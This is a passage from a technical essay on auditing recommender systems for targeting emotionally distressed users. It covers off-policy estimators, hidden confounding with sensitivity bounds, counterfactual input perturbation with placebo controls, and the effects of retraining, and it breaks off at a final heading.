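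A range is a more honest answer, because the log has no data on the discounts that would make up 70% of the state-blind policy's offers. The harm rate after those discounts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 9% to 79%. Bottou and colleagues report this kind of range separately from ordinary sampling error, and treat sessions with extreme weights as if the log had not covered them. More data of the same kind reduces the sampling error but does not narrow the range. Malmir and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ad ranking, and recommend a live experiment when a new policy would often show ads that the log does not cover.

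Missing support is common because many recommenders just show the top-scoring item. A little randomness helps only slightly. If the app showed flagged users a discount 5% of the time, each session with a discount would have a weight of 14, and the effective sample size would be about a tenth of the number of flagged sessions. But the company could easily defend collecting more of this data, since that would only require showing distressed users fewer credit offers.

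### Logs with randomised exposure

Netflix deliberately serves a small share of its traffic with a randomised policy and records the exact propensities, according to Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*. In their experience, this matters most for making offline estimates track live test results. Randomising whole ranked lists can make a service noticeably worse to use, so *ACT* (2025) describes a compromise in which a recommender shows two randomly chosen items in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests.

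Outside researchers can use a few public data sets. The largest with full user histories is probably *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), which was collected from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, each time the app recommended a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. The data set holds 1,186,059 of these insertions for 27,285 users, with 12 kinds of feedback, including likes, "hate" clicks and viewing time. Yahoo's news logs and the ZOZOTOWN data contain more random displays but no user identifiers, so researchers cannot use them to compare the same person in calm and distressed weeks.

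Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to measure how misleading ordinary logs can be. They compared the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos in the normal feed and in the random insertions. On average, users watched about 34% of a video's length in the normal feed and 13% in a random insertion. When they compared the two logs one content category at a time, differences in which videos each log showed most often accounted for only about a quarter of the average gap. The rest came from differences in how much of the same video users watched in each log, presumably in part because the recommender showed each video to people likely to enjoy it, though Zhang and colleagues make no causal claim. Their figures apply only to users who appeared in both logs and had seen at least five categories in the normal feed, about half of the original users.

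An auditor could use KuaiRand to test an estimator before applying it to a company's logs, but the dataset cannot replace those logs. Gao and colleagues removed advertisements from the pool as spam, and they keep the insertion probability secret for commercial reasons. The dataset also lacks the position of each inserted video and any record of users' moods or finances.

### Ranked lists and repeated offers

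Most services show several offers at once. If a page has three slots and the shop has 200 offers, there are about 7.9 million possible pages, and the deployed policy will have shown almost none of them often enough to weight. Analysts usually get round this with the item-position model, which assumes that a user's response to an offer in one slot doesn't depend on the offers in the others. Each slot j then gets its own weight:

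V_IPM = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [π(aᵢⱼ | xᵢ, j) / π₀(aᵢⱼ | xᵢ, j)] × rᵢⱼ

The assumption is doubtful for credit offers, which may be much more tempting next to an expensive sofa. The formula also needs an outcome for each slot, so the shop must be able to trace a missed payment to the offer that led to it.

Rankers with no randomness remain a problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes methods for their logs that need only a weaker support condition, but even that condition fails when the new policy also has no randomness. For that case, the paper suggests using information from similar items, which again means relying on a model.

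The estimates so far describe how a single session would have gone if everything before it had stayed the same. Bottou and colleagues state this restriction explicitly, asking what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The restriction is a serious limitation for distress, because a credit offer accepted in January can cause the money worries that flag the user in March. A state-blind policy might therefore have produced fewer flagged sessions. The 12.5% figure leaves out any such benefit.

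To estimate the effect of a whole sequence of offers, the auditor multiplies together the weights from each session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that this method assumes that the deployed policy had some chance, at every step, of making the offer the new policy would make, and that no unrecorded factor influences both the offer and what follows. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the log must also cover the kind of history the new policy would create, such as that of a distressed user who has seen hardly any credit offers for months.

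Multiplied weights quickly become extreme. With the propensities in the example, a thousand users with five flagged sessions each would give an effective sample of about nine users. With ten sessions each, it would take about 12,000 users to give an effective sample of one. Narita and colleagues show how this affects accuracy in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, which takes many decisions in sequence. The mean squared error of inverse propensity weighting was between 101 and 301, depending on how random the log was, while that of their cross-fitted doubly robust estimator was between 5 and 11. An auditor can realistically estimate the effect of a few offers this way, but hardly the effect of a year of offers.

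### How the estimates compare with live tests

Malmir and colleagues checked several estimators against an A/B test at Meta in which six ad-ranking policies each served a separate share of live traffic. They estimated each policy's click rate from logged data and compared it with the live rate. Meta's system did not log propensities, because steps after ranking, such as caching and audience targeting, also affect which ads appear. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict which policy an ad display came from, and computed the weights from its probabilities.

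On average, the direct method missed the true click rate by 14.1% of its value, inverse propensity weighting by 4.1% and the doubly robust estimator by 1.9%. But the estimators were poor at picking the best of the five new policies. Weighting succeeded in 24% of trials and the best doubly robust variant in 44%, compared with 20% for guessing. This was a hard test because the policies were almost tied, with an estimated difference of 0.15% between the top two. An auditor who wants to distinguish a harm rate of 25% from one of 12.5% has a much easier task.

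Results elsewhere vary widely. Bottou and colleagues randomised the score threshold for placing ads in a prominent position on Bing, and logged 22 million result pages. They used these logs to estimate the effect of lowering the threshold by 18%, and the estimates closely matched results from separate traffic where Bing had actually lowered it. Narita and colleagues had much less success at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, where an algorithm chose among about 55 ad designs. The typical error was 73% of the true click rate for inverse propensity weighting and 57% for their own estimator. Some of this error may be noise in the benchmark, which averaged only about 2,700 ad displays for each campaign and six-hour period.

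None of these tests checked an estimate for a vulnerable subgroup. Kong and colleagues come closest, but their groups are types of display on the Netflix screen. One redesign of the artwork model raised the offline estimate by 2.2% on one type and 1.7% on another, but produced no significant gain in the live test. The researchers could not check the estimate for each type, because members see several types in one session and the live test gave only an overall result. Auditors would have the same difficulty with users who have both distressed and calm sessions.

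### The choice of outcome

These tests also measured clicks, revenue or viewing, and an estimator that is accurate for clicks may be much less accurate for missed payments, which are rarer and arrive months later. The choice of outcome can even reverse the verdict. Suppose flagged users accepted 400 of the 800 credit offers and 60 of the 200 discounts. The same weights then give an estimated acceptance rate of

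(400 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 36%

The actual rate was 46%. A company that judges policies by acceptances would conclude from this log that the state-blind policy is a bad idea, even though that policy would halve the missed payments. Search companies have faced a similar problem. Bottou and colleagues mention deceptive ads that attract many clicks and lead to spam sites.

Netflix scores each kind of interaction for its long-term value and uses the scores to weight its training data. Kong and colleagues describe this as optimising for members' long-term satisfaction. That may be close enough to welfare for most viewers, but it is a risky substitute for someone who uses a service compulsively, because their compulsion would count as satisfaction in a score based on continued use.

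Since the weights do not depend on the outcome, an auditor can estimate acceptances, returns, complaints and missed payments from the same log with almost no extra work. The auditor should ideally publish all the estimates, and state which outcome counts as harm before calculating them.

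## When the logs leave out what the recommender knew

The 12.5% estimate for the state-blind policy relied on the assumption that the app showed the credit offer with a probability of 0.8 in every flagged session. Suppose the recommender also used each user's number of night purchases that week, but the company left this input out of the log. Users who make more purchases at night tend to be more distressed. The recommender showed these users the credit offer more often, and they were also more likely to miss a payment whichever offer they saw. The missing input is then a hidden confounder, a variable that influenced both the offer and the outcome but is absent from the auditor's data.

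| Night purchases | Offer | Sessions | Missed payments | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Credit | 350 | 150 | 43% |
| Many | Discount | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Few | Credit | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Few | Discount | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The totals match the earlier table, but the app showed credit with a probability of 0.875 to users with many night purchases and 0.75 to the rest. With the weights that follow from these propensities, the estimated harm rate is

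(150 × 0.343 + 7 × 5.6 + 90 × 0.4 + 3 × 2.8) / 1,000 = 13.5%

The auditor's figure of 12.5% is too low because three quarters of the discounts went to users with few night purchases, who make up only 60% of the flagged sessions. This made discounts look safer than they would be if everyone received them. The error is one percentage point here, but it favours the state-blind policy, so the company would be right to object.

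### Logged and re-estimated propensities

If the app had recorded its propensity in each session, the auditor could have computed the correct weights without seeing the night purchases, because 0.875 and 0.75 already reflect them. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that when the designer of a policy also chooses how it randomises, a condition that off-policy evaluation depends on is met by construction.

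Without recorded propensities, the auditor has to estimate them from whatever inputs the log does contain. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the error this causes. With π̂₀ for the estimated propensity, π₀ for the true one, π for the policy under evaluation and r for the outcome,

bias = average over the log of r × π(a) × [1/π̂₀(a) − 1/π₀(a | x)]

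The true propensity appears in the formula, so an auditor who lacks it cannot calculate the bias and subtract it.

The usual checks don't reveal the problem either. One compares how often each offer appears in the log with the propensities, but these always match if the auditor got the propensities by counting offers. Another uses the average weight, which exposed the wrong propensities in the previous section. Jeunen and London prove that with propensities counted this way, the average weight is 1 for any new policy, whether or not the log is confounded. In the shopping log it is (800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 1. Self-normalising divides the estimate by this average, so it wouldn't change the result. The doubly robust estimator can fail too, because the missing input can make both its model and its propensities wrong.

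Jeunen and London show how bad this can get in a synthetic experiment with two items. Everyone likes the general item, which earns an average reward of 0.7. The niche item earns 1 from one group of users and 0 from the other. The logging policy usually shows each group its preferred item, but shows the other item with probability ε. They drew two million samples, hid the groups from the estimator, and varied ε and the sizes of the groups.

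If the groups are equal and ε is 10%, nine in ten displays of the niche item go to people who love it. The confounded estimate for showing it to everyone is therefore 0.9, but the true value is 0.5, so an analyst would wrongly prefer it to the general item. With equal groups, the estimates rank the two items correctly only if the logging policy makes the wrong choice more than 30% of the time. More data would not help, because two million samples already leave almost no sampling error.

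### How ordinary engineering hides inputs

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue that companies often have this problem too, even though in principle they should not, because a company's recommender can only act on information the company has. The researchers, who work at the advertising company Criteo, describe three routine practices that make models ignore inputs that influenced past recommendations.

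Dropping a feature can make a recommender's earlier logs misleading as training data. In one simulation, a recommender chooses among ten items using one feature, and on day 2 the team adds another. The click rate rises, but the team decides that the new feature isn't worth the engineering cost and goes back to its old training procedure. That procedure worked before, but now it fails because the day 2 log reflects choices based on a feature that the new model doesn't use. Clicks fall on day 3 and recover on day 4, once the training data come from a policy that no longer uses the feature.

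If versions A and B in an A/B test both train on the combined log but only B uses the extra feature, A remains confounded for as long as the test runs. Splitting the work between teams has a similar effect. When one team predicts clicks and another sales, each with its own features, each model leaves out something that helped determine the recommendations in its training data.

Merkov and colleagues are concerned with lost clicks, but an auditor works from the same logs. If a shop retires its late-night flag in June and deletes the column, the offers in the May log still depend on the flag, but the log no longer shows it. A log from the ranking team may likewise omit inputs that the candidate selection team used.

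A feature that affects the outcome but had no influence on the recommendation does not confound the estimate. So although nearly every log lacks a record of distress, this alone does not bias the estimate. Bias arises when the recommender responded to distress through inputs that the auditor doesn't have, which is what the auditor suspects.

The word "pervasive" in the title overstates the evidence. Merkov and colleagues admit that companies do not publish these details, and call their view of industry practice reasonable speculation. *PUID* (2026), which proposes a way to train recommenders despite hidden confounding, also describes the problem as widespread. An auditor should probably assume that some inputs are missing unless the company can show otherwise.

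### How strong a hidden input would have to be

An auditor who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. The method goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain the link. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found believable.

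For weighted estimates, the auditor assumes that the true odds of seeing the credit offer differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ in either direction. The night purchases satisfy this for Γ = 2, because the estimated odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the true odds are 7 for one group and 3 for the other.

With Γ = 2, the true odds in any session lie between 2 and 8, so the propensity lies between 0.667 and 0.889. The weights can then vary as follows:

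- credit offer: from 0.3 / 0.889 = 0.3375 to 0.3 / 0.667 = 0.45
- discount: from 0.7 / 0.333 = 2.1 to 0.7 / 0.111 = 6.3

The estimate is highest if every session with a missed payment has the largest possible weight, and lowest if each has the smallest:

highest = (240 × 0.45 + 10 × 6.3) / 1,000 = 17.1%

lowest = (240 × 0.3375 + 10 × 2.1) / 1,000 = 10.2%

So the harm rate under the state-blind policy is between about 10% and 17%. That is still well below the observed rate of 25%, which confounding does not affect.

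To find the Γ at which the conclusion fails, the auditor raises Γ until the upper end reaches 25%. The weights also have to average 1. More precisely, the weights on credit sessions must add up to 300 and those on discount sessions to 700, because the state-blind policy would make that many offers of each kind in 1,000 sessions. At Γ = 2 this makes no difference. Above Γ = 7/3, however, the 240 missed payments after credit offers can no longer all have the largest weight, because the other 560 credit sessions need at least 0.3 × (1 + 1/(4Γ)) each. The most that remains for the missed payments is

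300 − 560 × 0.3 × (1 + 1/(4Γ)) = 132 − 42/Γ

The ten missed payments after discounts can still have the largest weight, and contribute 10 × 0.7 × (1 + 4Γ) = 7 + 28Γ. The upper end reaches 250 missed payments per thousand sessions when

132 − 42/Γ + 7 + 28Γ = 250

which gives Γ ≈ 4.3. Without the constraint, the answer would be 3.7, and the finding would look more fragile than it is. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, make this criticism of Zhao and colleagues' method, whose ranges are almost always too wide because it leaves out constraints of this kind. They also prove that the worst cases for the two offers can occur together, so the auditor is entitled to add them up.

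The auditor can't determine the right value of Γ from the log, but can use known inputs as a benchmark. In the earlier breakdown by basket size, the app showed credit in 90% of flagged sessions with large baskets and 57% of those with small ones, or odds of 9 and 1.3. If the log had lacked basket size, the auditor would have estimated odds of 4 for everyone and been wrong by a factor of up to 3.1. A Γ of 2 is therefore not especially cautious. With a Γ of 3.1, the upper end is about 21%, so the conclusion would still hold even if the log lacked one input as influential as basket size.

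These ranges do not include sampling error. Zhao and colleagues add it by resampling the log, as for the exposure gap, and taking a low percentile of the resampled ranges' lower ends and a high percentile of their upper ends. For Γ = 2 and independent sessions, this would widen the range to roughly 9% to 21%, mainly because the log contains only ten missed payments after discounts. The conclusion would then fail at a lower Γ, somewhere between 2.5 and 3.

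However, the worst case is odd, because the credit offers can do more harm than estimated only if the app tended not to show them to the people they would harm. A recommender that exploits distress does the opposite. If the auditor is willing to rule out more harm than estimated, the credit offers contribute at most 0.3 × 30% = 9 points, and the conclusion holds up to a Γ of about 5.5, again before accounting for sampling error.

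Dorn and Guo show that, for normally distributed outcomes, the range narrows as the recorded variables predict the outcome more accurately, even if Γ stays the same. An auditor who can choose only a few extra log columns should ask for the best predictors of missed payments.

### Why long sequences defeat the method

The calculation covers one offer. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens over many. Its Γ is based on the ratio of two users' odds, not the ratio of one user's odds to the average, so the night purchases would count as 7/3, or about 2.3.

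In their simplest example, adapted to the shop, half of the users have hidden money troubles and will miss a payment whatever the app does, while the other half never will. With Γ = 2, the probability that the app shows credit is 59% for the troubled users and 41% for the others in every session. Credit has no effect on missed payments, so 50% of users would miss one if the app always showed it.

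The auditor estimates the effect of always showing credit from users who happened to see it every time. After one session, 59% of them are troubled. Each further session multiplies the odds by √2, so after ten the odds are 32 to 1. The auditor therefore estimates that 97% of users would be troubled under a policy that always shows credit, and 3% under one that never does. Even unlimited data would give the same wrong estimates. A valid range has to allow for errors of this size, so after ten offers it includes almost every possible value.

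Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful ranges only by assuming that the hidden variable affected a single decision. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which unrecorded illnesses influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival and later decisions depend on recorded measurements. They generated the data with a true Γ of 5. Their method could confirm that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer confirm this at 1.75. They describe extending the method to even a handful of confounded decisions as an open problem.

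A hospital admission may fit this assumption, but a recommender usually doesn't, since it receives the same hidden input at every visit. An auditor could perhaps use the method for a one-off decision, such as a credit limit set when the user joined. For repeated offers, it is safer to give a separate range for each offer and make no claim about cumulative harm.

### Instruments and randomised traffic

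Jeunen and London mention two kinds of extra data that can help, instrumental variables and interventions. An instrument changes which offer users see but is otherwise unrelated to whether they miss a payment. Suppose the lender's server fails at random, and the app shows every flagged user a discount during these outages. In the night-purchase example, 6.8% of flagged users would miss a payment during an outage, compared with 25% otherwise. Since 80% of flagged users normally see credit, seeing credit instead of a discount raises the harm rate by (25 − 6.8) / 0.8 ≈ 22.8 points among those users.

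This estimate requires no information about night purchases, but it describes only the users whose offer the outage changed. To evaluate the state-blind policy, the auditor has to assume that credit would do the same harm to everyone else. That assumption gives 6.8 + 0.3 × 22.8 = 13.6%, close to the true 13.5%. The method fails if outages are more common late at night, when more users are distressed.

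Randomising a small share of traffic requires fewer assumptions. The shop could set aside 5% of flagged sessions and show credit in them with a probability of 30%, using a random draw that ignores every input. The average harm rate in those sessions would then be an unbiased estimate of the state-blind policy's harm rate, and it would not depend on Γ. But the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. Out of 1,000 flagged sessions, only 50 would be randomised, and the 95% interval would extend about nine points either side, making it wider than the whole range for Γ = 2. With 20,000 flagged sessions, it would extend about two points either side.

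The slice can also help correct the rest of the log. In a study of the video app Kuaishou, Zhang and colleagues first tried to make the normal feed match the random insertions by adjusting for each user's average viewing. This reduced the error in comparisons between content categories by only 21%. They did better when they measured the gap between the two logs for each category in late April and used it to correct the normal log in early May. The average error was then 2.5% of a video's length, compared with 5.3% when they used one correction for all categories. A shop could do the same for missed payments, but it would have to wait three months for the outcomes, and the recommender may have changed by then.

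## Changing the inferred-state features and re-running the recommender

Missing inputs are a problem for auditors who can only study a recommender's past choices, but an auditor who can run the recommender can set the inputs directly. In counterfactual perturbation, the auditor changes chosen inputs, holds the rest fixed, and re-runs the recommender to see whether its output changes. If the auditor holds a user's night purchases fixed, for example, those purchases can't explain a difference between the runs.

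The auditor needs a working copy of the recommender, which in practice requires the company's cooperation or a regulator's order. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that an outsider cannot re-query a live platform's algorithm with modified inputs and has to operate accounts instead.

### The procedure

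The auditor starts from real sessions, such as the 1,000 flagged sessions in the shopping app's log, with the inputs exactly as the recommender received them. For each session, the auditor

1. runs the recommender on the recorded inputs;
2. runs it again on the same inputs;
3. changes the inferred state, leaves everything else alone, and runs it once more;
4. checks whether the changed inputs made more difference to the output than simply running the recommender twice.

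The repeat run matters because the app picks offers partly at random. If it shows credit with probability 0.8, two identical runs produce different offers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of sessions. If changing the state lowers the probability to 0.3, the offers differ in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of sessions, but about half that many would differ without the change. The overall share of credit offers is easier to interpret, since it falls from 80% to 30%. If the recommender also returns its propensities, comparing them avoids the random variation, as it does with logs.

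All runs must use the same model version, stock and campaign budgets, and each must go through every stage from candidate selection to ranking. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why in *FunnelAudit*, using a film recommender that selects candidates by nine parallel methods, called retrieval routes. Each route proposes up to 200 films, a merging step keeps 200 in total, and a ranking model picks ten to display. For one real user, *Mary Poppins* came 15th and was not displayed. One route had never proposed the film but had supported its competitors. When this route was switched off, with three others already off, *Mary Poppins* got through the merging step and finished sixth. An auditor who re-ran only the ranking model on the old candidates would have missed this change.

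### An explicit distress score

Changing the features is easiest when a shop calculates a distress score between 0 and 1 and feeds it to the recommender. The auditor lowers the score from, say, 0.9 to 0.1 in every flagged session, and tries values in between because the recommender may respond only above some threshold. If the shop calculates other features from the score, such as membership of a "likely to want credit" segment, the auditor must recalculate those too.

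If the credit share falls, the policy uses the score. If it doesn't, the recommender may still respond to distress through other inputs. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a recommender as counterfactually fair if changing a user's sensitive features would not change the recommendations, when features that causally depend on the sensitive ones can also change and all others stay fixed. The hour, the session length and the searches can all depend on distress, so an auditor who holds them fixed tests only whether the recommender uses the score.

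### A bundle of proxies

When there is no score, or the score makes no difference, the auditor can change proxies such as the hour, the session length and the search terms. Changing them one at a time fails when one proxy can stand in for another. For example, a recommender might have learned to show credit whenever a session has at least two of three signs: it takes place after midnight, lasts more than two hours, or includes searches about debt. A session with all three still has two after any single change, so three separate tests would find nothing. Changing all three together would replace the credit offer with a discount.

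*FunnelAudit* measured a similar effect among retrieval routes. It counted a route as responsible for an outcome if switching it off changed that outcome, either alone or after some set of other routes had been switched off. Across 258,809 cases from three data sets, switching off one route at a time found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsible routes, depending on the data and how the system merged its candidates. These percentages do not carry over to proxies, because routes are not facts about a user. But they suggest changing the whole bundle first, then trying smaller combinations to see which inputs matter.

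### An edited history

A bad fortnight also leaves traces in the user embedding, which remain after the auditor has changed the hour and the search terms. The auditor can replace the events of that fortnight with those of a calmer one, have the system recalculate the embedding, and re-run everything. (Editing the embedding itself is also possible, but only once the auditor knows how it represents the state.)

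Researchers already explain recommendations by editing a user's history to find a change that would have produced a different list. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026) compares eleven such methods on six recommenders. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that one method sometimes needed large edits, altering a dozen items or more. An auditor shouldn't use these methods unchanged, because they search for any edit that changes the list, and a large enough edit of almost any kind will change somebody's recommendations. The auditor should instead define a calm history before running any tests.

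### Cen and Shah's test

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, give a formal rule for deciding when two outputs differ too much. Their test enforces regulations of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly under inputs x and x′", for every pair of inputs on a list. In the shop, x could be a session with a low distress score and x′ the same session with a high one. The auditor only has to run the algorithm on both and examine the resulting feeds, without seeing its code or any user's data.

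The test treats a feed of m items as m independent draws from a probability distribution with unknown parameters θ. The auditor estimates the parameters from each feed, using the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance, and calls the estimates θ̃ and θ̃′. The algorithm fails if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one can learn θ from a feed, and r is the number of parameters. The auditor chooses ε, the acceptable rate of false alarms. The last term is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε.

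An auditor who cares only about credit needs a single parameter, the share p of credit items in the feed. The estimate is then the observed share, and I = 1/(p(1 − p)). Say that credit items fill 12% of the feed before the auditor raises the distress score and 20% after. The statistic is

(0.20 − 0.12)² / (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.061

With 200 items in each feed and ε at 5%, the threshold is (2/200) × 3.84 = 0.038, so the recommender fails. With 100 items, the threshold is 0.077, and a recommender with the same gap passes. A recommender with this gap fails only if each feed has at least 127 items.

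Cen and Shah prove that the false-alarm rate is at most ε as the feeds become very long. In the one-parameter case, they also prove that no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more violations. They extend the result to users' behavior by showing that if nobody can tell which inputs produced the feeds, nobody can work it out from decisions based on those feeds. They compare their estimator to the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed more closely than anyone else's.

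The test gives a strong guarantee against false accusations, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the recommender ignores a user's emotional state. If the true shares of credit offers were 12% and 20%, a test using 200-item feeds would detect the difference only about two times in three. The gap that passes at 100 items still means eight extra credit offers per hundred items every time a distressed user opens the app.

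The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful. If credit items always came in blocks of two from the same campaign, 200 items would carry about as much information as 100, and the eight-point gap would no longer be significant. If a rule spaced credit items evenly, the test would be too likely to miss a real difference.

The test isn't symmetric, because it uses the Fisher information from the first feed only. Starting from the 20% feed gives a statistic of 0.040, which barely fails. Cen and Shah suggest running the test in both directions or using the midpoint of the two estimates. The midpoint gives 0.048. The false-alarm rate applies to each pair separately, so about 5% of pairs will fail by chance, as when testing many offers. The auditor can set a permitted share of failures in advance.

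A more serious problem is that a company can pass the test by making its feeds more varied, which lowers the Fisher information. Cen and Shah welcome this incentive. If medical advice must not depend on politics, for example, the platform has a reason to show people on the left and right advice from each other's news outlets. With credit offers, however, the incentive is perverse, because the shop can pass by showing more credit to everyone. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to both shares, making them 22% and 30%. The gap is unchanged, but the statistic falls to 0.037 and the recommender passes with 200 items. An auditor should therefore publish the gap in percentage points next to the test result.

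### What outputs alone cannot reveal

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that most audits are misleading because they measure only what a recommender produced. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where D is the training data from all users, τ is information about this user, and A is the algorithm that learns a policy from D and applies it to τ. A narrow feed could come from any of the three. In their example, someone on Instagram watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Their feed may look just like that of someone to whom the algorithm has stopped offering anything else. Similarly, a page full of credit offers could reflect a user's long-standing habit of buying on credit.

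To separate the causes, the auditor changes one of them and runs the system again. The auditor first lists the permitted changes to D or τ, then defines the outcome, such as the next recommendation, and finally chooses a number that summarises how the outcome responds. Akpinar and colleagues give two such numbers:

reachability of item k = largest P(k is recommended) over all edits of up to B entries in the user's own history

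stability = largest distance between the old and new recommendation over all changes to the data of up to B other users

A high second number means that the recommendations are unstable. Neither metric was designed for emotional states, but an auditor could compare the reachability of the discount for the same people in calm and distressed weeks. If five edits could raise its probability to 90% in a calm week but only to 30% in a distressed one, users would have less control over their offers when distressed. The maximum depends on the most effective edit, even if users are unlikely to make it. Akpinar and colleagues mention averaging over random edits instead, which seems better suited to this purpose.

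Changing the training data, D, can help show where the pattern came from, which the output gap cannot. The shop's recommender learned from other people's late-night sessions to show credit offers in such sessions. An auditor could remove those sessions from D, retrain the recommender, and see whether a distressed user still gets the credit offer.

The 2022 paper only defines the metrics and considers a single next recommendation. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extend the metrics to several steps and calculate them on film ratings from about 6,000 users. For edits to past ratings, they keep the items the user rated and change only the ratings. For edits to future ratings, the recommender reacts to each new rating, so the items change as well. Users could change their recommendations more over five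 steps than over one.

The distinction matters for distress because the user's history depends partly on what the recommender offered. If the auditor keeps last month's credit offers and only changes the acceptances to refusals, the edited history describes a calm user who still saw a distressed user's offers. The future version avoids this, but the auditor then has to specify how a calm user would have responded to offers the recommender never made.

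### Impossible inputs and leftover traces

Changing inputs can produce sessions that could never occur. If the auditor shortens a four-hour session to ten minutes but leaves its 300 page views in place, the recommender has to extrapolate from training data that contain nothing similar, and its output may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the same criticism of popular methods that measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values between records without regard to the other features. The paper proposes replacements that take account of how features vary together, and finds that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) similarly considers how likely an edited input is when searching for an explanation.

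A simpler method, for an auditor with plenty of logs, is to copy the values from a real session. For each flagged session, the auditor finds a calm session by the same user and copies its hour, length, page views, searches and recent history together. If the user has no calm sessions, the auditor can use one from another user in the same region and income band who made similar purchases in earlier months. The copied values are consistent with each other, but they may not fit the inputs the auditor leaves unchanged.

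The opposite error is to change too little. If the auditor edits the hour and the searches but leaves the typing speed unchanged, the recommender may still be able to infer that the user is distressed. The auditor can check for this by training a classifier to distinguish the same users' flagged and unflagged sessions, using only the inputs the auditor intends to leave alone. If the classifier does better than chance, those inputs still contain information about the user's state.

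Cen and Shah acknowledge that auditors may need to change proxies too, but they treat how to construct such inputs as outside the scope of their paper. This omits much of the practical difficulty, because the quality of the test depends on the quality of its pairs of inputs.

### Placebo changes

Copying a whole calm session also brings over differences unrelated to mood. For example, the user may have been shopping for shoes during the calm session and for a sofa now. Any large change to the inputs will change some offers, so almost every large edit looks significant when compared with the difference between two identical runs.

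A placebo change is the same size as the real change but doesn't alter the emotional state. The auditor makes the real change by copying values from a calm session, and the placebo change by copying the same inputs from another flagged session by the same user. The auditor picks that session so that the hour shifts by about as much, and about as many history entries change, as in the real change. The distress score is a single number, so its placebo could be an equal change to an unrelated score, such as predicted interest in sport.

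With invented results for the 1,000 flagged sessions, in which the unchanged recommender shows credit 80% of the time, the comparison could look like this:

| Inputs changed | Credit share after real change | Credit share after placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress score | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| Score, hour, session length and searches | 52% | 77% | 25 points |
| All of these and the past month's history | 41% | 70% | 29 points |

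Testing only the score would have shown an effect of 4 points and missed most of the targeting. Without a placebo, editing the history would have shown an effect of 39 points, 10 of which come from disturbing the inputs at all. Placebos do not remove the influence of things that vary with mood, such as payday, and neither does comparing each user's own sessions in the logs.

### Retraining

All these tests use a frozen model, so they show how today's recommender responds to changed inputs but not how it would behave if retrained on changed data. This matters most when a company offers to fix the problem by deleting the distress score. In the table, the frozen model shows 4 points less credit when the score is low. But as with the late-night flag, a retrained model could reconstruct the score from other inputs, and the full gap could return.

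The auditor can change the inferred-state features and retrain the recommender, but a retrained model also differs from the old one for trivial reasons. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) trained four recommenders on records of music listening, place check-ins, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. They removed all randomness from training, changed one randomly chosen interaction by one user, and retrained each model. The ranked lists changed drastically for all users. A standard accuracy measure changed by at most 0.0009 in the results they tabulate, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

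Retraining therefore needs placebos too. If the auditor deletes 1,000 flagged sessions from the training data, they should compare the retrained model with models retrained after deleting 1,000 random unflagged sessions. With 20 of these placebo models, if deleting flagged sessions has the same effect as deleting random unflagged ones, the model without flagged sessions has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of showing the largest fall in credit offers.

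For a large platform, 21 training runs may be too expensive. Sharma and colleagues use a shortcut for one common type of model, in which editing a user's ratings updates only that user's embedding and leaves the item embeddings unchanged. This is reasonable for a single person's history, but it cannot show how the distress of thousands of people shaped the policy. An auditor with a limited budget might therefore retrain a smaller copy of the model and treat the result as suggestive.

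### What a null result shows

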